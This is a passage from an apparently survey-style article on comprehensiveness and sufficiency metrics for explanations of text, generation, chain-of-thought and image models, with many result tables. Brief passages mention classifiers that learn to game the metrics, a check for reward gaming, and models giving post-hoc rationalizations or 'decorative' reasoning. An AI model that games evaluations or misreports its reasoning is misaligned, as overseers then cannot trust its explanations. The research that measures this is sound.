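- Random rankings did best on monotonicity. Zhou and Shah consider that metric flawed, because it expects confidence to rise steadily, but words that count against the prediction return first and ought to lower it.

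All four also work by removing words, so good results on them do not rule out a weakness they share with the two target metrics.

Beam search might also find words that matter only in one peculiar fragment of a sentence, in which case small changes to the ranking should lower its scores sharply. Zhou and Shah tested this by adding random noise to every method's ranking. Beam search lost its advantage slightly faster than the others on some metrics, but it still scored best on comprehensiveness at the highest noise level. They also compared each method's scores with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is. Beam search came second to LIME in this comparison, which mainly tests plausibility.

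### Do better scores find the right words?

The most informative check used classifiers whose evidence was known. Zhou and Shah gave the sentences random labels, so the original words could not predict them, and then planted evidence for the new labels. They added a word such as "terrible" or "excellent", added a whole sentence, or replaced common words throughout the text (for example, turning every "a", "an" and "the" into "a" for one class and "the" for the other). They altered both classes in some tests and only one in others. The table shows each method's precision in finding the planted words, and its last row gives the unweighted mean of the six tests.

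| Planted evidence | Classes altered | Gradients | SHAP | LIME | Beam search | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | Both | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| One word | One | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| A sentence | Both | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| A sentence | One | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Replaced words | Both | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
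| Replaced words | One | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Average | | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

Beam search and LIME have the same average score for finding the planted words, even though beam search does better on the deletion metrics. However, the two sets of results come from different classifiers. Among the lower-scoring methods, the deletion metrics were a reasonable guide to how well a method found the planted words. Random rankings came last on both tests, and gradients did worse than SHAP on both. Integrated gradients were an exception, averaging only 0.62 on the planted words, slightly below plain gradients, despite a much higher comprehensiveness.

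Beam search beat other methods most clearly when Zhou and Shah added a sentence to the texts of only one class. Deleting that sentence leaves a text that looks exactly like one from the other class, so the prediction should reverse, which gives a high comprehensiveness score. When both classes contain planted sentences, deleting one leaves a text that belongs to neither class, and comprehensiveness is a poorer guide to the evidence.

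### Searching with a fixed budget

Hase and colleagues proposed a different search method, Parallel Local Search. It starts from ten random sets of words, makes small changes to each set, and keeps a change only if it improves the score. It runs separately for each metric and each rationale length. To make the comparison fair, they gave most methods a limit of 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Random search used its passes to try random sets of words and kept the one with the best score.

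The table shows the results for classifiers that Hase and colleagues had also trained on fragments of texts:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: random search | Comprehensiveness: Parallel Local Search | Sufficiency: LIME | Sufficiency: random search | Sufficiency: Parallel Local Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| BoolQ | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.48 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
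| Evidence Inference | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.39 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| FEVER | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| MultiRC | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.27 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

Parallel Local Search had the best sufficiency on every dataset and the best comprehensiveness on all but MultiRC. More surprisingly, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, including those on ordinary classifiers. Random search uses no information about the classifier except the scores of the word sets it tries. Its success suggests that many different sets of words can keep the classifier confident, so a highlight with an excellent sufficiency score may be only one of many.

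High scores were also easier to find on ordinary classifiers. On BoolQ, Parallel Local Search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.73 on them, but only 0.48 on classifiers trained with fragments. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend optimising explanations for these metrics only on classifiers trained with fragments. Zhou and Shah did not train their classifier this way, so part of their search's advantage may come from how the classifier reacts to odd fragments.

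Madsen and colleagues likewise ran beam search on models they had trained to handle masked words. Word omission occasionally did better than beam search, which keeps only some of the possible rankings and can discard the best one early.

### Can both conclusions be right?

Zhou and Shah recommend explanations that optimise the metrics, while Hsia and colleagues reject the metrics as benchmarks. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A search on a fixed classifier finds the words whose removal changes its output most, which can help a developer check whether the classifier depends on a suspicious word. A search on a wrapped classifier would instead find the words that best trigger the detector. How informative the search is therefore depends on how the classifier reacts to shortened texts.

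When an explanation is optimised for a metric, its score on that metric also isn't evidence of its quality. A comprehensiveness of 0.740 shows only that the beam search worked. Zhou and Shah accept that other evidence is needed, and suggest testing whether explanations help people find misleading patterns in the data, check a model for unfairness or make better decisions. They add that recent studies cast doubt on whether current explanations help with any of these tasks.

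The wrapper is less of a threat in everyday research, because nobody builds one by accident. Training a classifier only on full texts does not reward it for learning what a rationale looks like. But if training rewards high confidence on rationales and low confidence on the remaining text, a network could learn to recognise the two kinds of fragment, much as the wrapper does, without its developers intending it.

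### Training a model to have better explanations

Some training methods aim for better explanations less directly. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains RoBERTa to sort short requests, such as questions to a bank, by what the user wants. It also penalises the model when its integrated gradients scores differ from target scores. The best version combines targets from an earlier RoBERTa model, from LIME applied to a larger language model, and from a new method called CAP. CAP gives the larger model a list of all possible classes, hides random words, and estimates how much each word helps distinguish the right class.

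The paper reports ERASER's metrics as evidence that the trained models are more interpretable, after dividing each by the probability for the full text. These are its results on Banking77, a set of banking requests in 77 classes:

| | Ordinary training | Training with combined targets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.63% | 93.51% |
| Accuracy on misleading requests | 70.29% | 84.97% |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 56.73% | 68.21% |
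| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 35.87% | 23.98% |

The better scores may well reflect a real change in the model, but they do not show that its explanations became more faithful. Training that makes the model concentrate on a few important words can raise comprehensiveness even if the old model's explanations were just as accurate, as with the two linear models Edin and colleagues compared. The results also include no random baseline.

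The accuracy on misleading requests looks like stronger evidence, because it is measured on complete texts. The researchers had GPT-4o create these requests by inserting keywords from a wrong class or substituting them for the right ones. But the researchers used CAP to choose which classes to confuse and to compile the keywords, which may favour models trained with CAP's scores. Training on integrated gradients alone still raised this accuracy to 77.91%, so CAP's advantage probably does not explain the whole improvement.

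Researchers also train language models to give more faithful explanations in words, using other metrics. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward two 8-billion-parameter models for mentioning the factors that affected their decisions. The models' scores rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 on the training tasks and 0.691 on tasks left out of training. Cheah also checked the models' behaviour for signs of gaming the reward and reports ruling this out.

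*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on explanations constructed to match each model's own predictions. The faithfulness scores of its 13-billion-parameter models improved by 0.094 to 0.292, while training on the correct answers often improved scores by less than 0.01 or lowered them. The training explanations were limited to one word. When the researchers removed that limit on a set of tweets, one model's scores rose from 0.216 to 0.451 and from 0.074 to 0.154 for two styles of explanation, but fell from 0.246 to 0.231 for the third.

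## How are the metrics used on generated text and on explanations a model writes?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure changes in the probability that a classifier gives to one of a few classes. A text generator gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary each time it writes a token. To apply the metrics to a generator, researchers have to decide which of these probabilities to use and how to combine them into one score.

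Choosing what to score is easy when the answer is a single word. Huang and Chan instruct a model to reply to a film review with only "Positive" or "Negative" and score the position of that word. The choice is harder for longer answers, because several continuations may be equally good and no single word represents the answer.

### Scoring a sequence

Zhao and Shan offered a solution in *ReAGent* (2024), which adapted the soft metrics to generated text. These metrics erase part of each token according to its attribution score. Instead of following one probability, the adapted versions compare the model's whole distribution over the next token before and after the change. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

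H = (1/√2) × √Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the original probability of token i, and qᵢ is its probability after the change. The scores also use H₀, the distance between the original distribution and the one the model gives when every input token is zeroed:

soft comprehensiveness = H(important words removed) / H₀

soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H(important words kept)) / H₀

Higher is better for both. The distance can behave very differently from a drop in one probability. In an invented example, a model continues "My favourite city in Japan is" with original probabilities of 0.64 for "Tokyo" and 0.36 for "Kyoto".

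| Tokyo | Kyoto | Osaka | Fall for "Tokyo" | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.36 | 0.45 |

The first change reverses the model's choice but has the smallest distance. The last change makes the model more confident in its original choice. ERASER would give it a negative comprehensiveness, but the adapted metrics count it as a large effect. They measure how much the words affected the output, not whether the words supported what the model wrote.

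To score a longer text, researchers repeat the calculation at several positions and average the results. Huang and Chan do this at every fifth generated token. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) has models write ten tokens and scores all of them. At each position, the input is everything before it, including what the model has just written. If a model continues a sentence about the video game Super Mario Land with "developed and published by Nintendo", the words "developed and published by" are part of the input when it reaches "Nintendo". A plain average gives "by", which the grammar almost forces, as much weight as "Nintendo", which requires knowledge.

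### Cutting words from a prompt

A generator's next token depends heavily on where the prompt stops. One prompt in the *Noiser* experiments is "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "basketball". If a test removes "of", the natural next word becomes "of", and the probability of "basketball" at that position drops sharply, though the model may still write "basketball" one word later. ERASER's formula would give "of" a high comprehensiveness score mostly because removing it changes which word should come next.

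Prompts also contain instructions, and damaging these can change the form of the answer. For Llama, Huang and Chan end each prompt with the markers that open the assistant's turn, because without them the model may ignore the required format, which would spoil a deletion test. Basu and Chakraborty keep the instruction and leave only the text blank when they measure a model's score for an empty input.

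The wording of an instruction can change a generator's faithfulness score even when the instruction is left intact, so the score describes the model and the prompt together. Basu and Chakraborty tried five wordings with GPT-2 on sentences from film reviews. The words with the most attention beat random words 72.7% of the time with one wording, but only 43.4% with another.

### Noiser

Noiser is an attribution method that tries to avoid unnatural inputs by adding a little random noise to a token instead of deleting it. It works in three steps:

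1. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's top prediction unchanged.
2. It takes the smallest of these amounts, so that the same noise is safe for every token.
3. It adds that much noise to one token at a time and records how far the probability of the original prediction falls.

A token gets a high score if a small disturbance to it lowers the probability a lot. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues repeat this with ten random noise vectors to make the result more stable.

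The Noiser paper compares Noiser with nine other methods on six models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The three tasks were completing facts (Known), recalling a related word after a distracting sentence (LongRA), and continuing an encyclopedia-style text (WikiBio). The paper reports the logarithm of the ratio of each method's score to the score of random attributions, so 0 means no better than random. The table gives averages over the six models for Noiser and for occlusion, which blanks out one part of the input at a time and scored best among the other nine methods on LongRA and WikiBio.

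| Task | Soft sufficiency: Noiser | Soft sufficiency: occlusion | Soft comprehensiveness: Noiser | Soft comprehensiveness: occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.50 | 0.19 |
| LongRA | 0.60 | 0.51 | 4.47 | 2.49 |
| WikiBio | 1.64 | 1.21 | 3.94 | 2.46 |

The paper's main results use the sum of the two metrics, and Noiser ranked first on this sum for every model and task. Most of its lead came from comprehensiveness. Its sufficiency was only slightly better than occlusion's on the first two tasks, and for one Qwen model on LongRA it was −0.96, well below random.

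On LongRA, eight of the nine rival methods each have the same total for both Gemma models to four decimal places, which is probably a copying error. On Known and LongRA, the team kept only the examples that each model completed correctly, so the results don't cover explanations of mistakes.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues added a test that does not use the soft metrics. They gave a much larger model the half of the words in each Known prompt that a method ranked highest, and asked it to guess the missing word. The larger model guessed correctly from 45% of Noiser's selections and 51% of occlusion's. This tests whether the words contain enough evidence for the answer, not whether the original model used them, but the result makes Noiser's advantage look less general.

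### How much text does each method keep?

The soft metrics favour methods with higher average scores, which could affect results like these. Huang and Chan measured the effect on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
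| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing each token's internal representation. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Random scores beat every established method in the table, apparently because they kept four to ten times as many words.

Their correction raises every score to a power, α, chosen so that the average of the new scores equals a target, π. For example, one method might give four words the scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and another might give them 0.81, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01. The rankings are the same, but the first method keeps 1.6 words on average and the second only 1.08. With π set to 0.27, α is 2 for the first method and 1 for the second, which makes the two sets of scores identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting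 curve as the final score.

The correction removes an unfair advantage without changing any ranking, but it does not make the inputs natural. In Huang and Chan's formula, one random draw determines whether a word's whole embedding is kept or zeroed. In the *Noiser* version, each number in the embedding has its own draw. Huang and Chan's formula is much closer to ordinary deletion, with chance determining which words are removed.

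They tested nine sets of scores, including random ones, on three classification datasets and two generation datasets. After the correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, as they should. No method was clearly best on sufficiency, but Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models.

That second result is weak. The comprehensiveness scores for Llama on BoolQ are far larger than the others, at 2.398 for Grad-ELLM, because a partly erased text can change the model's output more than a fully zeroed one. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average on Llama would be 0.550, behind Value Zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). On Mistral, its lead over DeepLIFT was only 0.003. Huang and Chan also used the same metrics to choose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM should combine for each dataset and model.

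More importantly, all the methods generally beat random scores only when π was above 0.5, meaning the sufficiency test kept more than half the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed the extra context or the methods ranked the wrong words highest. Either way, the result is discouraging for anyone who wants to explain a generator's output with a few highlighted words.

### Asking the model which words mattered

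People can also ask a language model to name its own evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Shiyuan Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the sentiment of sentences and score the importance of their words. If the model copies its evidence exactly from the input, a researcher can delete those words and ask again, as with any other rationale.

In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study a common arrangement in customer service and public administration, where people write in their own language and staff read a model's explanations in English. They translated test examples from e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. They then had two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, label each example, copy one to three short passages as evidence, and write a brief explanation. The explanation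 was in either the input language or English, but the evidence was always in the input language, so the deletion tests were the same in both conditions.

Like Sun, they counted label changes instead of measuring probabilities, so higher is better for both metrics. They replaced the removed words with a placeholder. Each cell shows the score with an explanation in the input's language, then the score with an English one.

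| Task and language | Qwen: comprehensiveness | Qwen: sufficiency | Llama: comprehensiveness | Llama: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Chinese | 0.58 → 0.51 | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.64 → 0.57 | 0.30 → 0.36 |
| e-SNLI, Hindi | 0.72 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.39 | 0.68 → 0.60 | 0.27 → 0.33 |
| e-SNLI, Arabic | 0.66 → 0.48 | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.78 → 0.66 | 0.19 → 0.29 |
| e-SNLI, Bengali | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.45 → 0.40 | 0.41 → 0.47 |
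| FEVER, Chinese | 0.93 → 0.50 | 0.12 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| FEVER, Hindi | 0.58 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.61 | 0.25 → 0.20 | 0.62 → 0.67 |
| FEVER, Arabic | 0.63 → 0.24 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.32 → 0.12 | 0.57 → 0.69 |
| FEVER, Bengali | 0.36 → 0.17 | 0.49 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.49 |
| HateXplain, Chinese | 0.71 → 0.52 | 0.25 → 0.38 | 0.88 → 0.68 | 0.11 → 0.26 |
| HateXplain, Hindi | 0.62 → 0.57 | 0.31 → 0.36 | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.16 → 0.18 |
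| HateXplain, Arabic | 0.64 → 0.53 | 0.29 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.18 → 0.20 |
| HateXplain, Bengali | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.27 → 0.33 | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.17 → 0.19 |

With English explanations, comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24 comparisons. The fall in comprehensiveness was statistically significant in 19 of them. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.01, so the models had not become worse at the tasks.

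The chosen evidence also overlapped more with human rationales in six of eight comparisons on e-SNLI and six of eight on FEVER, but in only four of eight on HateXplain. Bilingual raters scored how convincing some of the explanations were, and their scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the overlap. The overlap scores are rough. For e-SNLI, the team translated written human explanations and looked for exact matches in the input, which in Arabic found only 47% of the explanation's words.

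The language of the explanation can affect the evidence even though the model writes the evidence first, because the instruction to explain in English is in the prompt from the start. When Banerjee and colleagues put the explanation before the evidence, the results hardly changed. Five wordings of the prompt also gave the same pattern. For Qwen on Hindi e-SNLI, comprehensiveness varied by about 0.03 between wordings, compared with the gap of 0.26 between languages.

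### Evidence or summary?

Higher sufficiency with lower comprehensiveness means that the cited passages are enough for the answer, but the model can reach the same answer without them. This is true of a good summary, which contains enough to reach the conclusion even though the rest of the text also supports it.

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen must compare a Hindi version of "It was raining, so she took an umbrella and left the house" with the claim that she used an umbrella because of the rain. When Qwen explained its answer in Hindi, it cited both the rain and the umbrella, and masking those words changed the answer. When it explained its answer in English, it cited only the rain, and masking that phrase did not change the answer. Qwen apparently reached its answer without the phrase about rain, although its English explanation, that the rain "directly supports" the claim, sounds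 reasonable.

Banerjee and colleagues found that switching to English explanations lowered both comprehensiveness and human overlap in 51% of Qwen's examples from HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, compared with 22% on e-SNLI. They suggest that slang and cultural references are lost in English. In one Chinese example, Llama cited a slur when it explained itself in Chinese but left it out when it explained itself in English. Masking the other hostile words then left the label unchanged.

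They call the combination of higher sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness the signature of "post-hoc rationalization", a justification made up after the decision. That claim is too strong, because when a text repeats its evidence, a model can correctly cite one passage it used and still give the same answer without it.

The models may also have become less sensitive to masking. For Qwen on Hindi e-SNLI with Hindi explanations, masking the evidence changed the label 72% of the time, and masking everything else changed it 75% of the time. With English explanations, these rates were 46% and 61%. Both rates fell in all 24 comparisons. If the masked texts went through the same prompts, an instruction that made the labels more stable would produce this pattern whatever evidence the model cited. Masking random passages of the same length would help to distinguish the two possibilities, but the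 main results do not include that test.

Their advice is still sensible. They recommend testing explanations in the language of the input, reporting both metrics along with any measure of human overlap, and treating English explanations as summaries for convenience. Human overlap is a poor substitute for the deletion tests even when everything is in English. Basu and Chakraborty studied attention and gradient highlights from three models on e-SNLI, and found almost no correlation between overlap with human rationales and how often the highlights beat random words in the deletion tests.

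### Deleting steps of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can delete some of the sentences and ask the model to answer again from the rest, which resembles comprehensiveness. They can also keep only a few sentences, which resembles sufficiency. Neither test needs access to a model's internals, so both work on commercial models that people can only reach through an interface.

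Basu and Chakraborty extended ICE, their comparison with random selections, to reasoning steps and compared it with raw ERASER-style scores in 120 settings. They counted a raw score above 0.5 as a pass for ERASER and a win rate above 55% as a pass for ICE. They report that the two comprehensiveness verdicts differed in 44% of cases, and that the ERASER verdict was more favourable in 92% of those. For Llama 70B on a commonsense test, for example, raw comprehensiveness was 0.95, but the win rate against random selections was only 19%. Deleting almost anything from the reasoning seems to have changed the output, so a high raw score was weak evidence that the selected steps were especially important.

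The 44% disagreement rate must cover sufficiency as well as comprehensiveness. The paper reports 53 disagreements, 49 of them in ERASER's favour, and 53 is 44% of the 120 settings, which combine ten models, six tasks and two metrics. Only 60 of those settings concern comprehensiveness, and some of the listed disagreements are about sufficiency. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of models. The abstract mentions three frontier models, but the table for the ERASER comparison names six models, so three can't be the right number there. The appendix describes a separate test of three unnamed models and doesn't explain the difference.

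The result also depends on the pass mark of 0.5, which ERASER did not set. A stricter pass mark would have produced fewer disagreements of this kind. The results do show that a raw score for reasoning steps is hard to interpret without a random baseline.

In the three-model test, Basu and Chakraborty combined the two measurements into one score:

reasoning score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Necessity is the win rate for deleting a fifth of the steps, and sufficiency is the win rate for keeping only a fifth. High sufficiency is a good result in ERASER, but here it lowers the score, on the reasoning that if a few steps are enough, the model did not need the others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two models scored 0.86, while the third scored 0.01 despite the highest accuracy (95%). The paper calls the third model's reasoning "decorative".

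That label fits mathematics better than simple tasks. The same model scored 0.00 on sentences from film reviews, but one step may be enough to recognize that a sentence is positive. The unit of deletion also affects the score. In a small test on 50 mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B's necessity score was 0.13 when the researchers deleted tokens and 0.80 when they deleted whole steps.

Deleting a step tests whether the answer depends on the written text, but not whether the text records all the computation behind the answer. Suppose a model writes "12 × 4 = 48", and the answer stays the same after someone deletes that line. The model may have ignored the line, or it may have worked out 48 again without writing it down. If the answer changes, it did depend on the line, but unwritten computation may also have influenced it. Basu and Chakraborty similarly say that ICE measures behaviour, and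 that establishing more would require examining a model's internal representations.

### Explanations in the model's own words

A free-text explanation such as "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" can't be tested directly by deletion. Its words may not appear in the input, so there may be nothing to delete. Deleting the explanation itself can't affect the answer if the model wrote the answer first. Researchers have proposed several indirect tests, but these also need to be checked.

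Chan and colleagues checked deletion metrics by measuring how often they gave real attributions better scores than random ones. This test does not work for explanations written as sentences, because random text is not an explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) therefore create unfaithful explanations by changing the facts stored in a model. They call the resulting measure causal diagnosticity.

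Researchers make one copy of a model treat "Rihanna is a researcher" as true and another copy treat "Rihanna is a lawyer" as true. When asked "Is Rihanna a singer?", both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. A good metric, applied to the first copy, should therefore give this explanation a better score than "Rihanna is a lawyer".

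In the main experiments, they changed the models' beliefs by supplying the new facts in the prompt, and wrote the explanations to match. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on fact checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning. The table shows how often each metric chose the faithful explanation across the eight combinations of model and task.

| Metric | What it checks | Lowest | Highest | Average |
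|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | Whether the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simulatability | Whether the explanation helps to predict the answer | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Early answering | How much the prediction changes when the reasoning stops early | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Filler tokens | How much it changes when dots replace the reasoning | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
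| Adding mistakes | How much it changes after errors in the reasoning | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrasing | How little it changes when the reasoning has new wording | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | Whether the same input words influenced the answer and the explanation | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | The same | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

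Choosing at random would give 0.50, and no metric was significantly better than that on every test. Paraphrasing was the most reliable and did significantly better than chance on five of the eight tests. No metric was significantly better than chance on the questions that need several steps.

Early answering and filler tokens are similar to ERASER's metrics because both remove text and measure the change in the prediction, but none of these tests is an ERASER metric. Zaman and Srivastava note that early answering can also produce out-of-distribution inputs, because it may cut the reasoning off mid-sentence. Paraphrasing leaves normal sentences, which could explain its steadier results.

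The scores near zero are mostly due to ties, which count as failures. Ties occur because counterfactual edits and simulatability give all-or-nothing results. Zaman and Srivastava show this with two versions of the filler tokens metric. On fact checking with Qwen, the version that recorded only whether the answer changed scored 0.008, while the version that measured the size of the change scored 0.824.

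The method also depends on whether the model adopted the new belief. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring which explanation each altered model assigned a higher probability. It was nearly always the faithful one on fact checking, but less than half the time on analogies, perhaps because the new facts contradicted well-known ones about capital cities. The analogy results, including both extremes for CC-SHAP, are therefore poor evidence about the metrics. But bad edits can't explain all the differences in scores, because even on fact checking, the filler tokens metric scored 0.82 with Qwen and 0.28 with Gemma.

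## What replaces word deletion for images, speech, graphs and other data?

A text can lose a word and close the gap, but a photo has a fixed number of pixels, so something has to fill the hole. ERASER's formulas still work, because they need only a model's output before and after a change. For each kind of data, though, researchers have to choose what counts as a feature, how to remove it and which output to track. These are the usual choices:

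| Data | Feature | Removal | Output tracked | Link with ERASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Pixel, square patch or part of an object | Cover with one colour, blur or repaint | Probability of the predicted class | Separate and older tests |
| Images with written explanations | Image feature or word | Set to zero or replace with padding | Probability of the answer | Adapted from ERASER |
| Speech | Audio of one spoken word | Silence | Probability of the predicted class | Adapted from ERASER |
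| Tables | Column | Average or reference value | Probability or risk score | Some tools use ERASER's metrics |
| Graphs | Connection or property of a node | Delete or set to zero | Probability of the predicted class | Separate tests |

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed the best-known pair of image tests in *RISE* (2018), two years before ERASER was presented at ACL. The deletion test removes pixels starting with the most important, much as Samek and colleagues did with squares, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed. A smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a nearly empty image and adds the pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

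Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on human judgement. Many earlier evaluations checked whether an explanation highlighted the area inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. If a classifier recognises a car partly from the road, an explanation that highlights the road is correct, but it would score worse on such a test because the road is outside the box. ERASER separates plausibility from faithfulness for the same reason.

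The curves are closely related to ERASER's metrics. If both tests remove pixels in equal steps and average over every step, then:

comprehensiveness = original probability − area under the deletion curve

sufficiency = original probability − area under the insertion curve

For example, if the original probability is 0.90, the deletion area is 0.25 and the insertion area is 0.70, then comprehensiveness is 0.65 and sufficiency is 0.20. Zhou and Shah note that researchers have repeatedly proposed these two ideas under different names, including insertion and deletion. The main practical difference is that ERASER uses only five cut-offs and stops at 50%, while the image curves run from the full picture to an empty one.

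Petsiuk and colleagues removed pixels differently in their two tests. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the photo, because on a plain background the edges of the inserted area can create false evidence. For example, an oval piece of almost anything may look like a balloon. For deletion, they covered the pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often recognise what a small blurred area contains. Each choice makes sense for its own test, but the two scores therefore come from different kinds of damaged image.

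### One region, three removals

The removal method can change how an explanation is judged. In this invented example, a classifier gives a photo a 0.90 probability of showing a car, and an explanation highlights the road under the car. The table compares removing the road with removing random regions of the same size.

| Method of removal | Probability without the road | Comprehensiveness | Probability without a random region | Random comprehensiveness | Lead over random |
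|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked out | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Blurred | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Filled in with grass or other scenery | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Only filling in the road's region shows clearly that the classifier relies on the road more than on other parts of the photo. Blacking out the road gives a very high comprehensiveness score, but a black block anywhere in the photo confuses this classifier. Blurring the road gives a very low score because a blurred road still looks like a road.

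Filling in can also fail, because software that repaints a gap to match its surroundings may put a road back under the car, since cars are usually on roads. The probability would then stay near 0.90, and the road would seem not to matter.

*Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) uses this kind of repainting to test explanations of vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The method removes whole parts of an object instead of single pixels. One test repaints the least important parts and measures how often the predicted class stays the same. Another repaints the most important parts, which should change the predicted class. Both tests record only whether the class changes.

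These two tests add up the scores of all the pixels in a part, which favours large parts. For example, a bird's wing of 1,000 pixels with a score of 0.2 each has a total of 200. A beak of 100 pixels with a score of 0.9 each has a total of only 90, although each of its pixels matters more. Another test in the paper uses the average score per pixel, which would rank the beak first.

### How much of an image can go missing?

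Blocking a vision transformer's attention to a patch removes the patch from its input without changing any pixels. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) compared several ways to remove patches, including blocking attention, setting the pixels to zero, and swapping in a random patch from another image. It measured how far the predictions moved from those for the complete image.

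Most methods of removing patches caused little change when less than 25% of the patches were missing. Above that level, the models needed further training on incomplete images, and those trained with blocked attention or zeroed patches did best. This matters more for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness because the sufficiency test removes much more of the input.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues similarly for preferring deletion to insertion. Deletion starts from the real image, whereas insertion in that paper starts from a black one, which is very unlike the model's normal inputs. A complete deletion curve also ends with a nearly black image, but by then the probability is usually very low, so the last steps add little to the area under the curve.

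The paper also found that the deletion and insertion tests favour different levels of detail. Its method divides an image into a grid and scores each cell. As the grid became finer, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. A method that produces smooth, coarse heatmaps may therefore score well on insertion but poorly on deletion. The paper suggests this is why RISE does well on insertion while its own method leads on deletion.

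Some image models do not output a single class probability. An object detector, for example, draws labeled boxes around several objects. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) therefore measures how similar the detector's output for the damaged image is to the original detection.

"Sufficiency" also has other meanings in image research. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) uses the term for a test based on only the top 10% of patches, so its scores are not comparable with ERASER's.

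### Attention in language and vision transformers

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) presents one explanation method tested on text and another tested on images. It uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency only for the text method, taking the definitions from Ferrando and colleagues (2022).

The text method multiplies attention weights by their gradients, keeping only the positive gradients, so a word scores highly if the model attends to it and that attention supports the prediction. The best version uses only the attention from a special token that BERT uses to summarise the text. These are some of the results on BERT:

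| Explanation | SST-2: comprehensiveness | SST-2: sufficiency | IMDB: comprehensiveness | IMDB: sufficiency | AG News: comprehensiveness | AG News: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |
| Attention alone | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
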